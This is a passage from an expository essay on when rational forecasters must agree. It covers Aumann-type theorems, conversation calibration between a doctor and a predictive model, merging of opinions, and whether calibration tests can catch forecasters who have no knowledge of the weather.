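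Lehrer and Samet, in *Agreeing to agree*, worked out when two people can have common knowledge that their probabilities are equal. In essence, it must be common knowledge that neither can tell whether the event happened. That condition holds here, but it fails when the event is "both on", because someone whose switch is off knows that the event didn't happen.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that cases like this are rare in a mathematical sense. The LessWrong review gives an example in which two people each roll a fair die in private and want the probability that the results match. Both will always say one in six. But if the dice are slightly unfair, so that each face has a different probability, ranging from 16.4% to 17.0% for a six, an announcement of "17.0%" reveals a six. The other person then knows whether the results match.

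This rarity matters little in practice because it depends on forecasters announcing exact probabilities. If the dice players rounded to whole percentages, they would say 17% after rolling anything from a two to a six. Real forecasters round, and they do not know each other's evidence well enough to interpret a difference of a tenth of a percentage point.

### How long the conversation takes

A finite conversation could still outlast the people having it. Aaronson expected this to explain why honest, rational people go on disagreeing, and found the opposite. Suppose two people with a common prior want to be within ε of each other, except with probability δ. They need at most

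1/(δε²)

announcements, however much each of them knows. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000.

The proof uses the earlier result that a better-informed forecaster's Brier score is better by the average squared gap between the two forecasts. After Ann speaks, Ben knows her number as well as his own evidence, which is enough for his next forecast to score better than hers by the average squared gap. If they are still more than ε apart with probability at least δ, this gain is more than δε². Ann's reply then improves on Ben's forecast in the same way. A score between 0 and 1 can't improve by δε² more than 1/(δε²) times. For yes-or-no events, a calibrated forecaster's score is never worse than 0.25, so the limit in the example is actually 250.

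The announcements can also be short. Ann and Ben can both calculate the forecast of an onlooker who shares their prior and hears every message but has no private evidence. Each then need only say whether their own forecast is clearly higher, clearly lower or about the same. Aaronson proved that the number of messages still grows only in proportion to 1/(δε²).

Some conversations need nearly 1/ε² announcements. In Aaronson's example, each announcement reveals one private fact, which settles the current disagreement and creates a new one. If the two forecasters instead each send one message listing their facts, with more and more random noise further down the list, they will probably reach approximate agreement at once.

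The calculations are hard. Aaronson's method for people with limited computing power takes time that grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that equals a billion when δ and ε are both 0.1. Also, δ is a probability under the common prior, so if that prior is wrong about the world, the two may disagree more often than they expect. Aaronson concluded that the length of the conversation is not a major barrier to agreement, which brings back the question of where different priors come from.

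### Calibration in place of a shared prior

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, removed the prior. In their setting, a doctor and a predictive model assess one patient after another. For each patient, they take turns stating probabilities until their probabilities are within ε of each other, and then learn the outcome. Neither needs to know how the patients arise or how the other reasons.

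The assumption is a stronger form of calibration, which Collina and colleagues call *conversation calibration*. Each party must be calibrated given its own latest forecast and the other's last one. For example, among patients for whom the doctor has just said 40% and the model replies 60% in a given round, 60% must turn out to have the disease. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, in every round, and for the doctor's replies to the model.

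The constant forecaster in the alternating weather fails this test. It always rains on days when the other forecaster has just said 100%, so a reply of 50% is miscalibrated on those days.

If both parties pass, they agree to within ε on all but a fraction δ of days after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, which is again 1,000 when both are 0.1. To see why, suppose the doctor gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of having the disease, the model replies 60%, and 60 of them have it. The doctor's average squared error is 0.28 and the model's is 0.24, an improvement of 0.04, which is the square of the 20-point gap. As long as the parties still differ by more than ε on more than a fraction δ of days, every round lowers the average error by at least ε²δ. The same steps prove Aaronson's limit, but here they rely on counted frequencies.

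Forecasters with a shared and correct prior pass the test automatically, so Aaronson's result is a special case. The test requires less than full rationality because it leaves out everything said before the last two numbers. Collina and colleagues also give a procedure that makes any predictive model approximately pass, whatever its partner does. If the parties exchange only recommended actions, such as treatments, the limit falls to 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 in the example. Here ε instead measures how much worse each party considers the other's recommendation.

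Calibration is only approximate on a finite record. Once the record is long enough, the limit is 2/(ε²δ) rounds, or 2,000 in the example. Their procedure needs a number of days proportional to 1/(ε⁶δ³) to reach that point, which is a billion in the example. The proof needs this many days in the worst case, and ordinary data may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee agreement over a doctor's next hundred patients.

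*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) confirms that the record still serves as a kind of common prior for any two forecasters who are both calibrated on it. Under conversation calibration, each forecaster has also learned how informative the other's probabilities are.

### When agreement is also accurate

None of this helps with "exactly one switch is on". Ann and Ben pass all of these tests, yet in the first round they agree on a forecast that is no better than one made with no information.

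Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, found a condition that rules out such cases. Two people's evidence consists of *substitutes* if learning one person's evidence is worth no more to someone who already has the other's than to someone who doesn't. We can measure the worth by the improvement in the Brier score. The table compares three events that depend on the two switches. In the last one, an unseen coin toss picks one of the switches, and the event happens if that switch is on.

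| Event | Gain from seeing switch 1, for someone who has seen neither | Gain from seeing switch 1, for someone who has seen switch 2 | Where the announcements end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one switch is on | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Both switches are on | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0% or 100% |
| The switch picked by the toss is on | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0%, 50% or 100% |

Only the last event meets the condition, and it does so within every narrower set of cases that a conversation might leave open, as the condition requires. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if two people's evidence meets the condition and they roughly agree, both are close to the probability they would give if they shared all their evidence. The middle row shows that the condition is not necessary, since the switches are worth more together than apart, yet the announcements still reveal the whole truth.

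The 2025 follow-up, *Collaborative Prediction* by Collina, Gupta and colleagues, uses a weaker condition and a lower standard for success. It compares the agreed forecasts with the best rule of a certain kind, such as the best weighted sum of all the evidence the two parties hold. The condition is that whenever a rule of that kind using both parties' evidence beats a constant forecast, some rule using only one party's evidence also beats it, if only slightly. Weighted sums always meet this condition. Two people with a common prior who reach agreement by this kind of conversation therefore do at least about as well as the best weighted sum of everything they know, whatever the prior. For "exactly one switch is on", the best weighted sum is a constant 50%, so the guarantee is only that they do about as well as someone who always forecasts 50%.

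Collina and colleagues also show that going back and forth is essential. In one of their cases, no way of combining the two opening forecasts could match the best weighted sum. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) gives an example that illustrates why order matters. In a concrete version, one person knows how far wrong a thermometer is today, and another can read it. If the person who knows the error speaks first, their estimate of the temperature is the usual average, because the error alone gives no information about the weather, and the other person learns nothing from it. If the person with the reading speaks first, their estimate reveals the reading, and the other can correct it exactly. Kearns and colleagues prove that when people pass estimates in one direction only, a long enough chain works, provided that every piece of evidence keeps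 recurring along it. One person who hears everybody else once may still fall short.

Agreement can also be a poor reason to stop talking. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies two people who must choose an action together. In some cases they immediately agree on which action seems best, although a short exchange of well-chosen messages would lead them to a far better one. If they keep exchanging recommendations until the agreed action can never change again, the outcome is guaranteed to reach a certain minimum quality. But this can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of things each might have seen, and describing what they saw would be much quicker.

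*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of clues to show that probabilities carry more information than recommendations do. We can describe one of its cases with three fair coins. The chance of an event starts at 50%. It rises by 20 points if the first coin is heads and falls by 20 if it is tails. It then rises by 15 points if the first two coins show an even number of tails, and falls by 15 otherwise. Finally, it rises by 10 points if the three coins together show an even number of tails, and falls by 10 otherwise. Cora sees the first and third coins, and Dan sees the second.

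Suppose the coins are heads, tails, heads. Cora says 70%, Dan replies 55%, and Cora ends at 45%, the correct probability. If they could only say which way they would bet, Cora would say yes and so would Dan. Cora would learn nothing about the second coin from his answer, so she would say yes again. They would agree at every step and choose the worse bet, which happens in a quarter of all cases.

The probabilities have to be calibrated for the exchange to work. Shi and colleagues had language models solve mazes in pairs, with each model seeing a different view of the maze. When the models stated uncorrected probabilities, they often did no better than when they named a move. Once the probabilities were corrected using past outcomes, stating them helped consistently.

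### Why people still disagree

Forecasters in one tournament discussed catastrophic risks for months, and their forecasts remained far apart. Because the theorem is proved, people who openly disagree must violate at least one of its assumptions. Critics who question the theorem's relevance have pointed to three of these assumptions.

**People do not share a prior.** Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson's essay "Are Disagreements Honest?", as quoted by Econlib, presents the theorem as a case against honest disagreement. Someone's opinion summarises everything that person knows, so hearing it should remove any difference that comes from information alone and leave only a difference in priors. Aaronson, drawing on Cowen and Hanson, asks where that difference could come from. If it came from different friends or teachers, then the two people had the same prior before those influences, and their present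 opinions are just what each concluded from a different life. If it came from their genes, it is odd to trust an opinion you would have rejected with different genes.

The argument is less decisive than it sounds. It relies on every influence being evidence from which the person reasoned correctly, but a teacher can change what a child finds plausible without giving any evidence. You can also doubt your own prior without knowing which one to use instead.

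The prior must also cover much more than the event in question. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited*, a blog post, quotes an example from E. T. Jaynes's textbook on probability. Two television viewers both think a drug is 90% likely to be safe, but they disagree about how far to trust a presenter, who then announces that the drug is unsafe. One viewer thinks the presenter would hardly ever say this of a safe drug, and lowers the probability to 8%. The other thinks the presenter would say it of almost any drug, and stays at 90%.

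There are two good replies to the objection that people may not share a prior. The first is that priors need not be identical. Ziv Hellman proved in 2013 that if two people's priors are close, in a precise sense, then probabilities that are common knowledge between them are close too. The second is conversation calibration, which replaces the shared prior with a condition that people can check. It works for doctors, weather forecasters and others who answer many similar questions and learn the outcomes. It helps little in a dispute about capitalism and socialism, where there is no record to check.

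**Common knowledge is rare.** It involves an endless series of "she knows that he knows", which nobody has worked through. But approximate common knowledge is enough for approximate agreement. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) builds on a version of the theorem by Dov Monderer and Dov Samet in which the two people need only be confident of each other's probabilities, confident that the other is confident, and so on. Their probabilities can then differ only by a limited amount, which shrinks to zero as the confidence approaches certainty. In practice, two people can also create common knowledge of what they say by speaking openly to each other, and Aaronson's limit shows that they need not do this many times. Conversation calibration doesn't require common knowledge at all, since it depends only on the numbers and outcomes.

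**People doubt each other's rationality.** In an example from the same blog post, someone tosses a coin, and two people each consult a private device that is right 99% of the time. Alice's device shows heads and Bob's shows tails. If they trusted each other fully, both would move to 50%. But suppose each is sure of their own judgement and thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is irrational and would insist on the opposite result regardless of the evidence. When Bob reports 99% for tails, Alice raises her probability that he is irrational from 20% to 93%, but her probability of tails only from 1% to 4.6%. Bob does the same in reverse, so they still disagree almost as much as before.

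The reply is that this too is a difference in priors. Alice thinks there is no chance that she is irrational, and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that she is. With a common prior, each would have to consider themselves as likely to be irrational as the other considers them. Aaronson mentions a survey in which 94% of professors considered themselves better than their average colleague, which suggests that people rarely start with a common prior.

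A record of past cases can do much to settle how far Alice should trust Bob. When her device showed heads and Bob insisted on tails, the coin was tails about 5% of the time if her suspicion of him is justified, and about half the time if he is as reliable as she is. Once Alice is calibrated given both her own forecasts and Bob's, she gives his forecasts the weight their track record supports, whatever she thinks of his rationality.

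## Two forecasters who watch the same unending sequence

In conversation calibration, a doctor and a predictive model come to agree by responding to each other's predictions. Two forecasters can also come to agree without communicating, if they watch the same events for long enough. They start from different probabilities and see the same unending sequence of evidence, whereas the people in Aumann's theorem start from the same probabilities and see different evidence.

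David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem about this situation in 1962 and called the effect *merging of opinions*. Parmigiani (2012) summarizes it in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data." The theorem depends on the condition in brackets, which has an exact meaning.

### Two opinions about one coin

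Cora and Dan watch the same coin and don't know how biased it is. In an example from QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, one forecaster starts out as if they had already seen one head and eight tails, and the other as if they had already seen eight heads and one tail. Let Cora be the first and Dan the second. After n tosses with k heads, their probabilities for heads on the next toss are

Cora: (k + 1)/(n + 9) and Dan: (k + 8)/(n + 9).

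| Tosses | Heads | Cora | Dan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.1% | 88.9% | 77.8 points |
| 10 | 6 | 36.8% | 73.7% | 36.8 points |
| 100 | 60 | 56.0% | 62.4% | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 600 | 59.6% | 60.3% | 0.7 points |

The gap is always 7/(n + 9), because the number of heads cancels out. It shrinks at the same rate on any sequence, whether or not a coin produced it. In the alternating weather, Cora and Dan would both approach 50%, agreeing more and more closely while both missed the pattern.

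### What merging requires

The theorem assumes that each forecaster has a probability for every event that the endless sequence could settle, such as "the next 100 tosses include 70 heads" or "the long-run share of heads is above 64%". Each forecaster then conditions on every result. Suppose Cora gives a positive probability to every event to which Dan gives one. Then Dan gives probability 1 to the claim that, after enough tosses, Cora's probabilities will stay within any chosen margin of his own for all events about the remaining tosses at once. If Dan also gives a positive probability to every event to which Cora gives one, she gives probability 1 to this claim too.

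The proof follows a single number R, the probability that Dan's opening opinion gave to the exact sequence so far, divided by the probability that Cora's gave to it. Each toss multiplies R by Dan's forecast for what happened divided by Cora's. If Cora says c for heads and Dan says d, the value that Cora expects R to have after the next toss is

c × R(d/c) + (1 − c) × R(1 − d)/(1 − c) = R.

To Cora, R behaves like the bankroll of a gambler who plays a fair game and can't go into debt, and such a bankroll settles to a limit with probability 1. Because Cora gives positive probability to everything Dan does, Dan can also be sure that R settles, and that its limit isn't zero. In the coin example, if the share of heads settles at 60%, R settles near 17. Once R has settled at a positive number, the factors that multiply it must be close to 1, so the two forecasts of the next toss must be close.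 Proving the same for forecasts of the whole future takes more work.

Forecasts of the whole future also merge more slowly than forecasts of the next toss. If the coin lands heads about 65% of the time, then after 691 tosses Cora and Dan are within a percentage point of each other on the next toss, but they need about 340,000 tosses to be within a point on every future event. In QuantEcon's simulation of 600 tosses, they are about one point apart at the end on the next toss, but 23 points apart on the probability that the long-run share of heads is above 64%.

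### Forecasters who rule out what the other allows

Suppose Cora is certain the coin lands heads 30% of the time, and Dan is certain it lands heads 75% of the time. No toss changes either opinion, so their forecasts stay 45 points apart. Neither rules out any finite sequence of heads and tails, but Cora gives zero probability to a long-run share of 75%, which Dan considers certain, so the theorem doesn't apply.

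The condition can also hold in one direction only. Suppose Dan is still certain that the chance of heads is 75%, but Cora now thinks that 30% and 75% are equally likely. She gives a positive probability to every event that he does, so Dan is certain that their forecasts will merge. Cora thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will. If 15 of the first 20 tosses are heads, both forecast 75%, to the nearest percentage point. If 6 are heads, Cora forecasts 30% and Dan still forecasts 75%, and they will probably stay that far apart forever.

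Forecasts of the next toss can converge even when the condition fails. Suppose Cora always says 50%, and Dan's forecast for toss n is 50% plus 40/√n points, so he says 54% at toss 100 and 50.4% at toss 10,000. According to Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, whether forecasts of the whole future merge in cases like this depends on whether the squared gaps add up to a finite number. Here the sum is infinite. However many tosses they have seen, there is some event about the remaining tosses to which Cora gives probability 1 and Dan gives 0, although they nearly agree about each toss. If Dan adds 40/n points instead, the sum is finite and their forecasts of the whole future merge.

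The theorem also assumes that, for any endless list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Some Bayesians reject this assumption, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that without it some opinions merge with every compatible opinion and others do not.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only what the forecasters believe. Dan is certain that his forecasts and Cora's will merge, but he could be wrong. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) makes this point about the usual Bayesian reading of the theorem. In the first coin example, Cora and Dan both spread their probability over all possible biases, so each gives zero probability to a long-run share of exactly 65%. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the sequence produced by a coin with exactly that bias. Their forecasts merge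 anyway, but proving this takes a different theorem.

### Calibration on every set of days a program can pick

In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, Dawid (1985) started from the forecasters' records instead of their beliefs. He asked what follows if both pass a strict calibration test on the sequence that actually occurs.

Ordinary calibration groups days only by the forecast, but Dawid's test allows any grouping that a computer program could make in advance. Each morning, a program uses the past weather and any other information the forecaster has to determine whether to add that day to its set. It might select every odd day, every Tuesday after two wet days, or every day with a forecast above 70%. The forecaster passes if the difference between the average forecast and the fraction of wet days in the set shrinks to zero as the set grows, or if the program selects only finitely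 many days. A forecaster who passes for every possible program is *computably calibrated*.

Without some limit on the rules, only a forecaster who was always right in the long run could pass. For any record of weather, some rule selects exactly the wet days, and anyone who said 50% would fail under that rule. A natural remedy is to make testers choose their rule in advance. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), one of his interviewers describes computability as a valid replacement for this requirement when the sequence is infinite.

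The test is fair to Bayesian forecasters, who start from a probability distribution over all sequences and condition on what they see. Dawid proved that, for any one program, such a forecaster assigns probability 1 to passing the test. Because all programs can be put in one numbered list, the forecaster also assigns probability 1 to passing for all of them together, and so probability 0 to failing for any of them.

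Dawid's theorem concerns two forecasters who are themselves programs, in that each turns the past weather into a forecast by a fixed procedure. *If both are computably calibrated on the same sequence, then for any margin, however small, their forecasts differ by more than that margin on only finitely many days.*

To see why, suppose they differed by more than 10 points on infinitely many days. Then one of them, say Cora, was more than 10 points above Dan on infinitely many days. A program can pick out these days in advance by running both forecasters on the past weather each morning and selecting the day if Cora's number is more than 10 points higher. After any number of selected days, Cora's average forecast on them is more than 10 points above Dan's, so at least one of the two averages is more than 5 points from the fraction of those days that were wet. For example, if Cora averages 65%,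 Dan averages 50% and it rained on 58% of the days, then Cora is 7 points too high and Dan is 8 points too low. So they can't both be computably calibrated.

The forecasters need not have agreed about anything beforehand. Dawid notes that the proof requires no condition like the one in the 1962 theorem, and no assumption about what the two would have forecast on any other sequence. He regards both theorems as forms of a principle he calls Jeffreys's law. Under this principle, if no amount of data can separate two theories, there is no need to choose between them, because their predictions end up essentially the same.

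Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, calls the form of merging in Dawid's theorem rather weak, because it relies on rules that only select days. In a stricter test, a gambler starts with $1 and bets for or against rain at the forecaster's prices, never risking more than the gambler has. The forecaster passes if no computable betting strategy makes the gambler's fortune grow without limit. Any forecaster who passes is also computably calibrated, so two forecasters who pass must nearly agree too.

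The forecasters must also share the same information, which Ann and Ben, with their separate switches, do not. *On Individual Risk* shows that a weaker link remains if one forecaster knows more than the other and each passes the tests for their own information. On the days when the less informed forecaster says 40%, the better-informed one's forecasts vary but average 40% in the long run.

### Why no finite record is long enough

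Computable calibration depends only on the long run, so changing finitely many forecasts never affects it. A program could forecast 0% every day for a million days (more than 2,700 years) and then copy Dan's forecasts. If Dan is computably calibrated, so is the program. Dawid's theorem therefore doesn't determine the probability of rain tomorrow. *On Individual Risk* acknowledges that the method gives correct values only "at infinity" and no definitive risk for any single person.

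A finite record can't prove that a forecaster fails, either, because the averages might still agree in the long run. Dawid calls this a potentially serious difficulty and sees no way around it within his approach. In the 2023 conversation, Vladimir Vovk suggested that a test based on events of probability 1 seemed impractical. Dawid agreed that it was "completely unachievable", and added with a smile that he hadn't meant probability 1. The coin example does give a gap for every number of tosses, but only because we know exactly how Cora and Dan start. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, apply the idea behind Dawid's proof to finite data. This gives a way to correct models, but it doesn't lead to unique forecasts.

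### The deity who chose the rainy days

Roth and colleagues imagine a deity who chose the rainy days before the start of time, as if by tossing a fair coin for each day. One forecaster says 50% every day. Suppose another has seen the deity's list, and says 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the others.

The two forecasts differ by 50 percentage points every day, yet both fit the data. The forecaster with the list is right every day and is therefore calibrated on any set of days. The constant forecaster is computably calibrated with probability 1, because past weather gives no information about the deity's next choice. This means that no program that sees only past weather can select an infinite set of days on which the long-run share of rain is not half.

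This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because the perfect forecast is not computable. All possible programs can be put in one numbered list, and each produces at most one endless sequence of forecasts made up of 0s and 100s. The chance that the deity's random choices exactly match a given sequence is zero, and so is the chance that they match at least one sequence on the list. The proof fails at the step where a program runs both forecasters. The perfect forecaster is 50 points above the constant one on exactly the rainy days, and no program can select those days in advance. In the alternating weather, a one-line program can reproduce the perfect forecasts.

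If the programs could read the deity's list, the 50% forecaster would fail immediately. The correct forecast is 50% for someone who knows only past weather, and 0% or 100% for someone who has the list. Dawid therefore sees no conflict between believing that the weather is fully determined and giving rain a 50% chance.

Over any finite stretch of days, the difference between the two forecasters disappears. A computable program can store the deity's choices for the first million days and forecast 50% afterwards. It passes Dawid's test and is right on every one of those million days. We can't tell from records of past rain whether such a list exists. Roth and colleagues add that if we met a forecaster who predicted new days better than a constant forecast of 50% does, we would have to give up that forecast. In their view, data can force two parties to agree without bringing them to the truth.

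### Does agreement in the limit make forecasts objective?

Critics of Bayesian methods object that the starting probabilities are personal opinions. According to Vovk, merging became popular among Bayesian statisticians because it gives these opinions an element of objectivity. If the evidence eventually brings forecasters into agreement, their starting probabilities matter less.

Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, questions the certainty on which this defence rests. He uses a mild test that separates the days on which the forecaster gives snow at least a 50% chance from the rest, and checks calibration in each group. Any forecaster would fail this test if it snowed exactly when the forecast was below 50%. So no method is guaranteed to find the forecasts that Dawid's theorem makes unique.

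Belot then shows that, in one sense, such failures are normal. Two players take turns extending a weather record, each adding as many days as they like. One wants the forecaster to be calibrated on the resulting endless sequence, and the other, the spoiler, wants to prevent this. On each turn, the spoiler writes snow whenever the forecast is below 50% and dry weather otherwise, until the forecaster's average error in one group reaches 25 points. The spoiler can do this on every turn, so the errors never settle to zero and the spoiler always wins. Topologists treat a set of sequences as negligible when a spoiler can always make the players' sequence fall outside it. By this standard, the sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated are negligible, though a Bayesian forecaster gives them probability 1. In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot argues more generally that Bayesian approaches leave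 no room for humility about one's own prospects in certain problems.

Mark Schervish raised an earlier version of this worry in 1985, when he showed that for uncountably many sequences, no computable forecaster passes even the mild test. Dawid replied that every computable Bayesian forecaster gives the set of these sequences probability zero. This is true, but the probabilities that make the failures look rare come from the forecasters whose confidence is in question.

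Belot's measure also treats as negligible all sequences in which the share of snowy days settles to a long-run value. The spoiler can prevent this by writing snow until 99% of all days so far are snowy, and on the next turn writing dry days until only 1% are. Anyone who expects a fair coin to land heads about half the time in the long run has already rejected this idea of what is typical. Belot's argument is better as a challenge to the claim that reason *requires* certainty of success than as evidence that forecasters will fail. He himself says that it poses no special problem for practical statisticians, for whom calibration in the limit is a remote concern. Cisewski and colleagues published a rejoinder. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart argue in a 2019 reply that the rejoinder misreads Belot and that a stronger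 version of his argument is available.

Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that learning the same evidence doesn't always resolve disagreements between rational people and can drive them apart. Suppose Cora gives a bill a 10% chance of becoming law and Dan gives it 90%. Both think that a coin toss is fair and has nothing to do with the bill. Consider the event that the coin lands heads and the bill passes, or the coin lands tails and the bill fails. Both give this event a 50% chance. If the coin lands heads, the event happens only if the bill passes, so Cora's probability for the event falls to 10% and Dan's rises to 90%.

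In a 1979 experiment, people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime read the same mixed evidence and ended up further apart. Two psychologists later wrote that no imaginable rational method would produce this result. Nielsen and Stewart's examples show that polarization alone doesn't prove that anyone was irrational.

They also weaken the condition in the 1962 theorem and prove that a forecaster must then be certain that the two forecasters will either merge or end up as far apart as possible in their forecasts of the whole future. For example, the Cora who thought 30% and 75% equally likely gives each outcome a 50% chance.

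A defender of merging can answer that Cora and Dan disagreed about the bill from the start, and the toss only tied another event to that disagreement. If they then saw enough evidence about the bill, and neither had ruled out what the other allowed, the gap would close. The gap doesn't have to shrink with every observation. QuantEcon gives a case with two observations in which the first increases the expected distance between two forecasters from 0.20 to 0.23, and the second reduces it to zero.

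Permanent polarization is harder to answer, because the 1962 theorem excludes it by assumption. Dawid's theorem covers it, since it assumes nothing about the forecasters' starting opinions. If the coin lands heads 30% of the time, Dan's 75% remains 45 points above Cora's forecast forever, so he is miscalibrated. Two computable forecasters with the same information can't disagree forever about events whose outcomes they keep seeing unless at least one of them fails the test. They can still disagree about an event that happens only once, like the fate of the bill, and convergence in the limit gives no reason to call either forecast of such an event objective.

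## A forecaster with no knowledge who passes the calibration test

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the events. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes forecasting as a game in which the forecaster chooses a method and Nature chooses the weather. If the method produces a definite number each day, Nature can prevent calibration by sending rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. But some methods that pick the number partly at random become calibrated with probability 1 on every possible sequence of weather, using only past forecasts and outcomes.

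### Making the errors cancel

Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives a rule that is almost the same as the one he and Vohra first found in 1991. In a version with ten possible forecasts, the forecaster says 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and each number stands for a band ten points wide. The forecast 35% is on target if it has rained on between 30% and 40% of the days with that forecast. A number that the forecaster has never used counts as on target. Each morning the forecaster does the following:

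1. If any number is on target, forecast that number.
2. If none is, find two neighbouring numbers such that it has rained too often on the days with the lower one and too rarely on the days with the higher one.
3. Pick one of the two at random, giving each a chance proportional to the *other* one's error.

Such a pair always exists. The 5% band starts at 0%, so it can't have rained too rarely on the 5% days, and if 5% is off target, it has rained too often. Likewise, the 95% band ends at 100%, so if 95% is off target, it has rained too rarely. Somewhere between 5% and 95%, too much rain must change to too little.

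Suppose the pair is 35% and 45%. The forecaster has said 35% on 50 days, of which 26 were wet, 6 more than the band allows. The forecaster has said 45% on another 50 days, of which 18 were wet, 2 fewer than the band requires. Under the rule, the forecaster now says 45% with probability 6/8 and 35% with probability 2/8.

If it then rains, a 35% forecast raises the error of 6 to 6.6, and a 45% forecast reduces the error of 2 to 1.4. The square of the first error rises by 7.56 and the square of the second falls by 2.04, so with these odds the sum of squares rises by only 0.36 on average. If it stays dry, the average rise is 0.16. Whatever the weather, the expected sum of squared errors grows by at most 1 a day. After T days the errors at the ten numbers therefore add up to at most about √(10T) days, which is 10% of the record after 1,000 days and 1% after 100,000.

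The weather may depend on everything in the record, and even on the odds of 6 to 2, but not on the draw. If it could react to the announced number, this rule would fail too. Foster points out that the randomness hides only the last digit of the forecast. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) relaxes the test by blending days with nearly equal forecasts. A method with no randomness can then pass, even if the outcome depends on the forecast.

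Foster and Hart call such methods "backcasting" because they improve the past record without predicting anything. They suggest that this may help explain why many public forecasters are well calibrated. For instance, by June 2019 the website FiveThirtyEight had given a 10% chance on 107,962 occasions, and the event had happened on 9% of them. Foster and Hart think it is worth checking whether such forecasters' new errors tend to offset old ones, though they don't suggest that the forecasters hedge deliberately.

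Calibration is still not automatic. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's results on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists assigned a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists assigned 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. Foster's rule would have helped them little because it needs the outcomes of earlier forecasts.

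### No better test of a single forecaster

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can also pass a stricter test, if the test meets two conditions. It must end after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who states the true probabilities must pass with high probability, say 95%, whatever those probabilities are. For any such test, some randomized method passes with 95% probability, whatever the weather turns out to be.

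A forecaster with no knowledge can pass any one-day test that fails experts at most 5% of the time. When the chance of rain is 30%, an expert says 30% and sees rain 30% of the time, so the test must pass anyone who says 30% and sees rain. By the same reasoning, it must pass anyone who says 50%, whether or not it rains.

For longer tests, suppose Nature had to announce in advance the odds with which it would choose each sequence of weather. The forecaster could work out the true probability each day, state it, and pass 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem, first proved by John von Neumann in 1928, it doesn't matter which player announces their odds first in a game of this kind. So there must be odds with which the forecaster can choose its forecasts and still pass 95% of the time when Nature chooses second.

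The argument also proves the original calibration result, but it doesn't give a method anyone could run. With ten days and eleven possible forecasts, the forecaster has 11 to the power of 1,023 definite plans to choose among.

Keeping the test secret doesn't help. Foster and Vohra point out that the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones, and if each of those tests passes experts, so does the random choice. Scoring rules don't help either when there is only one forecaster. A tester who doesn't know how the weather behaves can't tell whether a Brier score of 0.25 is good, because it is the best anyone can expect if rain is as random as a fair coin toss, but poor if rainy and dry days alternate.

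Testers can avoid Sandroni's result, but each method has a drawback. A tester can ask for the forecaster's probabilities for every possible sequence of weather, including those that never occur. Some tests of this kind fail every ignorant forecaster, but they can take an extremely long time to do so. A tester can also assume that the weather is of a kind people can learn about, and fail anyone whose forecasts don't fit that assumption.

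Another way to catch forecasters with no knowledge relies on their limited computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that treats the outcomes as a number followed by its factors, and fails forecasters who did not expect the correct factors. To pass without knowledge, a forecaster would need a quick way to factor large numbers, which Foster and Vohra consider unlikely to exist.

So when two calibrated forecasters differ, one of them may know nothing about the weather. But a forecaster can't stay ignorant and pass every calibration test. Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra constructed a forecaster who is calibrated on every set of days that a computer program can pick out, again on any sequence. In the alternating weather, for instance, this forecaster must eventually give close to 100% on odd days. A forecaster who passes all of these tests must eventually find any pattern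 that a program could find, but we can't know when.

### Is calibration worth having?

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that calibration is a poor standard even for honest forecasters. Dawid proved that all Bayesian forecasters are certain they will be calibrated in the long run, so expecting to be calibrated gives no reason to prefer one consistent opinion to another.

In the short run, a forecaster can look better calibrated by hedging. Suppose the barometer owner expects 20 more days, ten with a 70% chance of rain and ten with a 10% chance, all independent. With honest forecasts, the expected calibration part of the Brier score is 0.015, because chance alone will move the two frequencies away from 70% and 10%. Saying 40% every day halves this to 0.0075, because the frequency of rain varies less over 20 days than over ten. A forecaster who wanted only to look calibrated would ignore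 the barometer, although this would raise the expected Brier score from 0.15 to 0.24.

Seidenfeld also thought that surveys of calibration are useless unless they account for connections between the questions, as when several depend on the same election.

These are good reasons not to rank forecasters by calibration, but calibration is still useful to anyone acting on a forecast. Foster and Hart describe a traveller who arrives in a strange city and hears the chance of rain. Locals may have learned from experience which forecasts call for an umbrella, but the traveller doesn't need that experience if the forecasts are calibrated. A timid traveller can take an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 20% and a hardy one when it is above 99%, and both rules will work in every city with calibrated forecasts.

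Foster and Hart also describe a large online retailer whose old sales forecasts were not calibrated. The staff who placed the orders had learned to buy more than the forecasts suggested. When a much more accurate and calibrated model replaced the old one, the retailer lost money until those staff adjusted.

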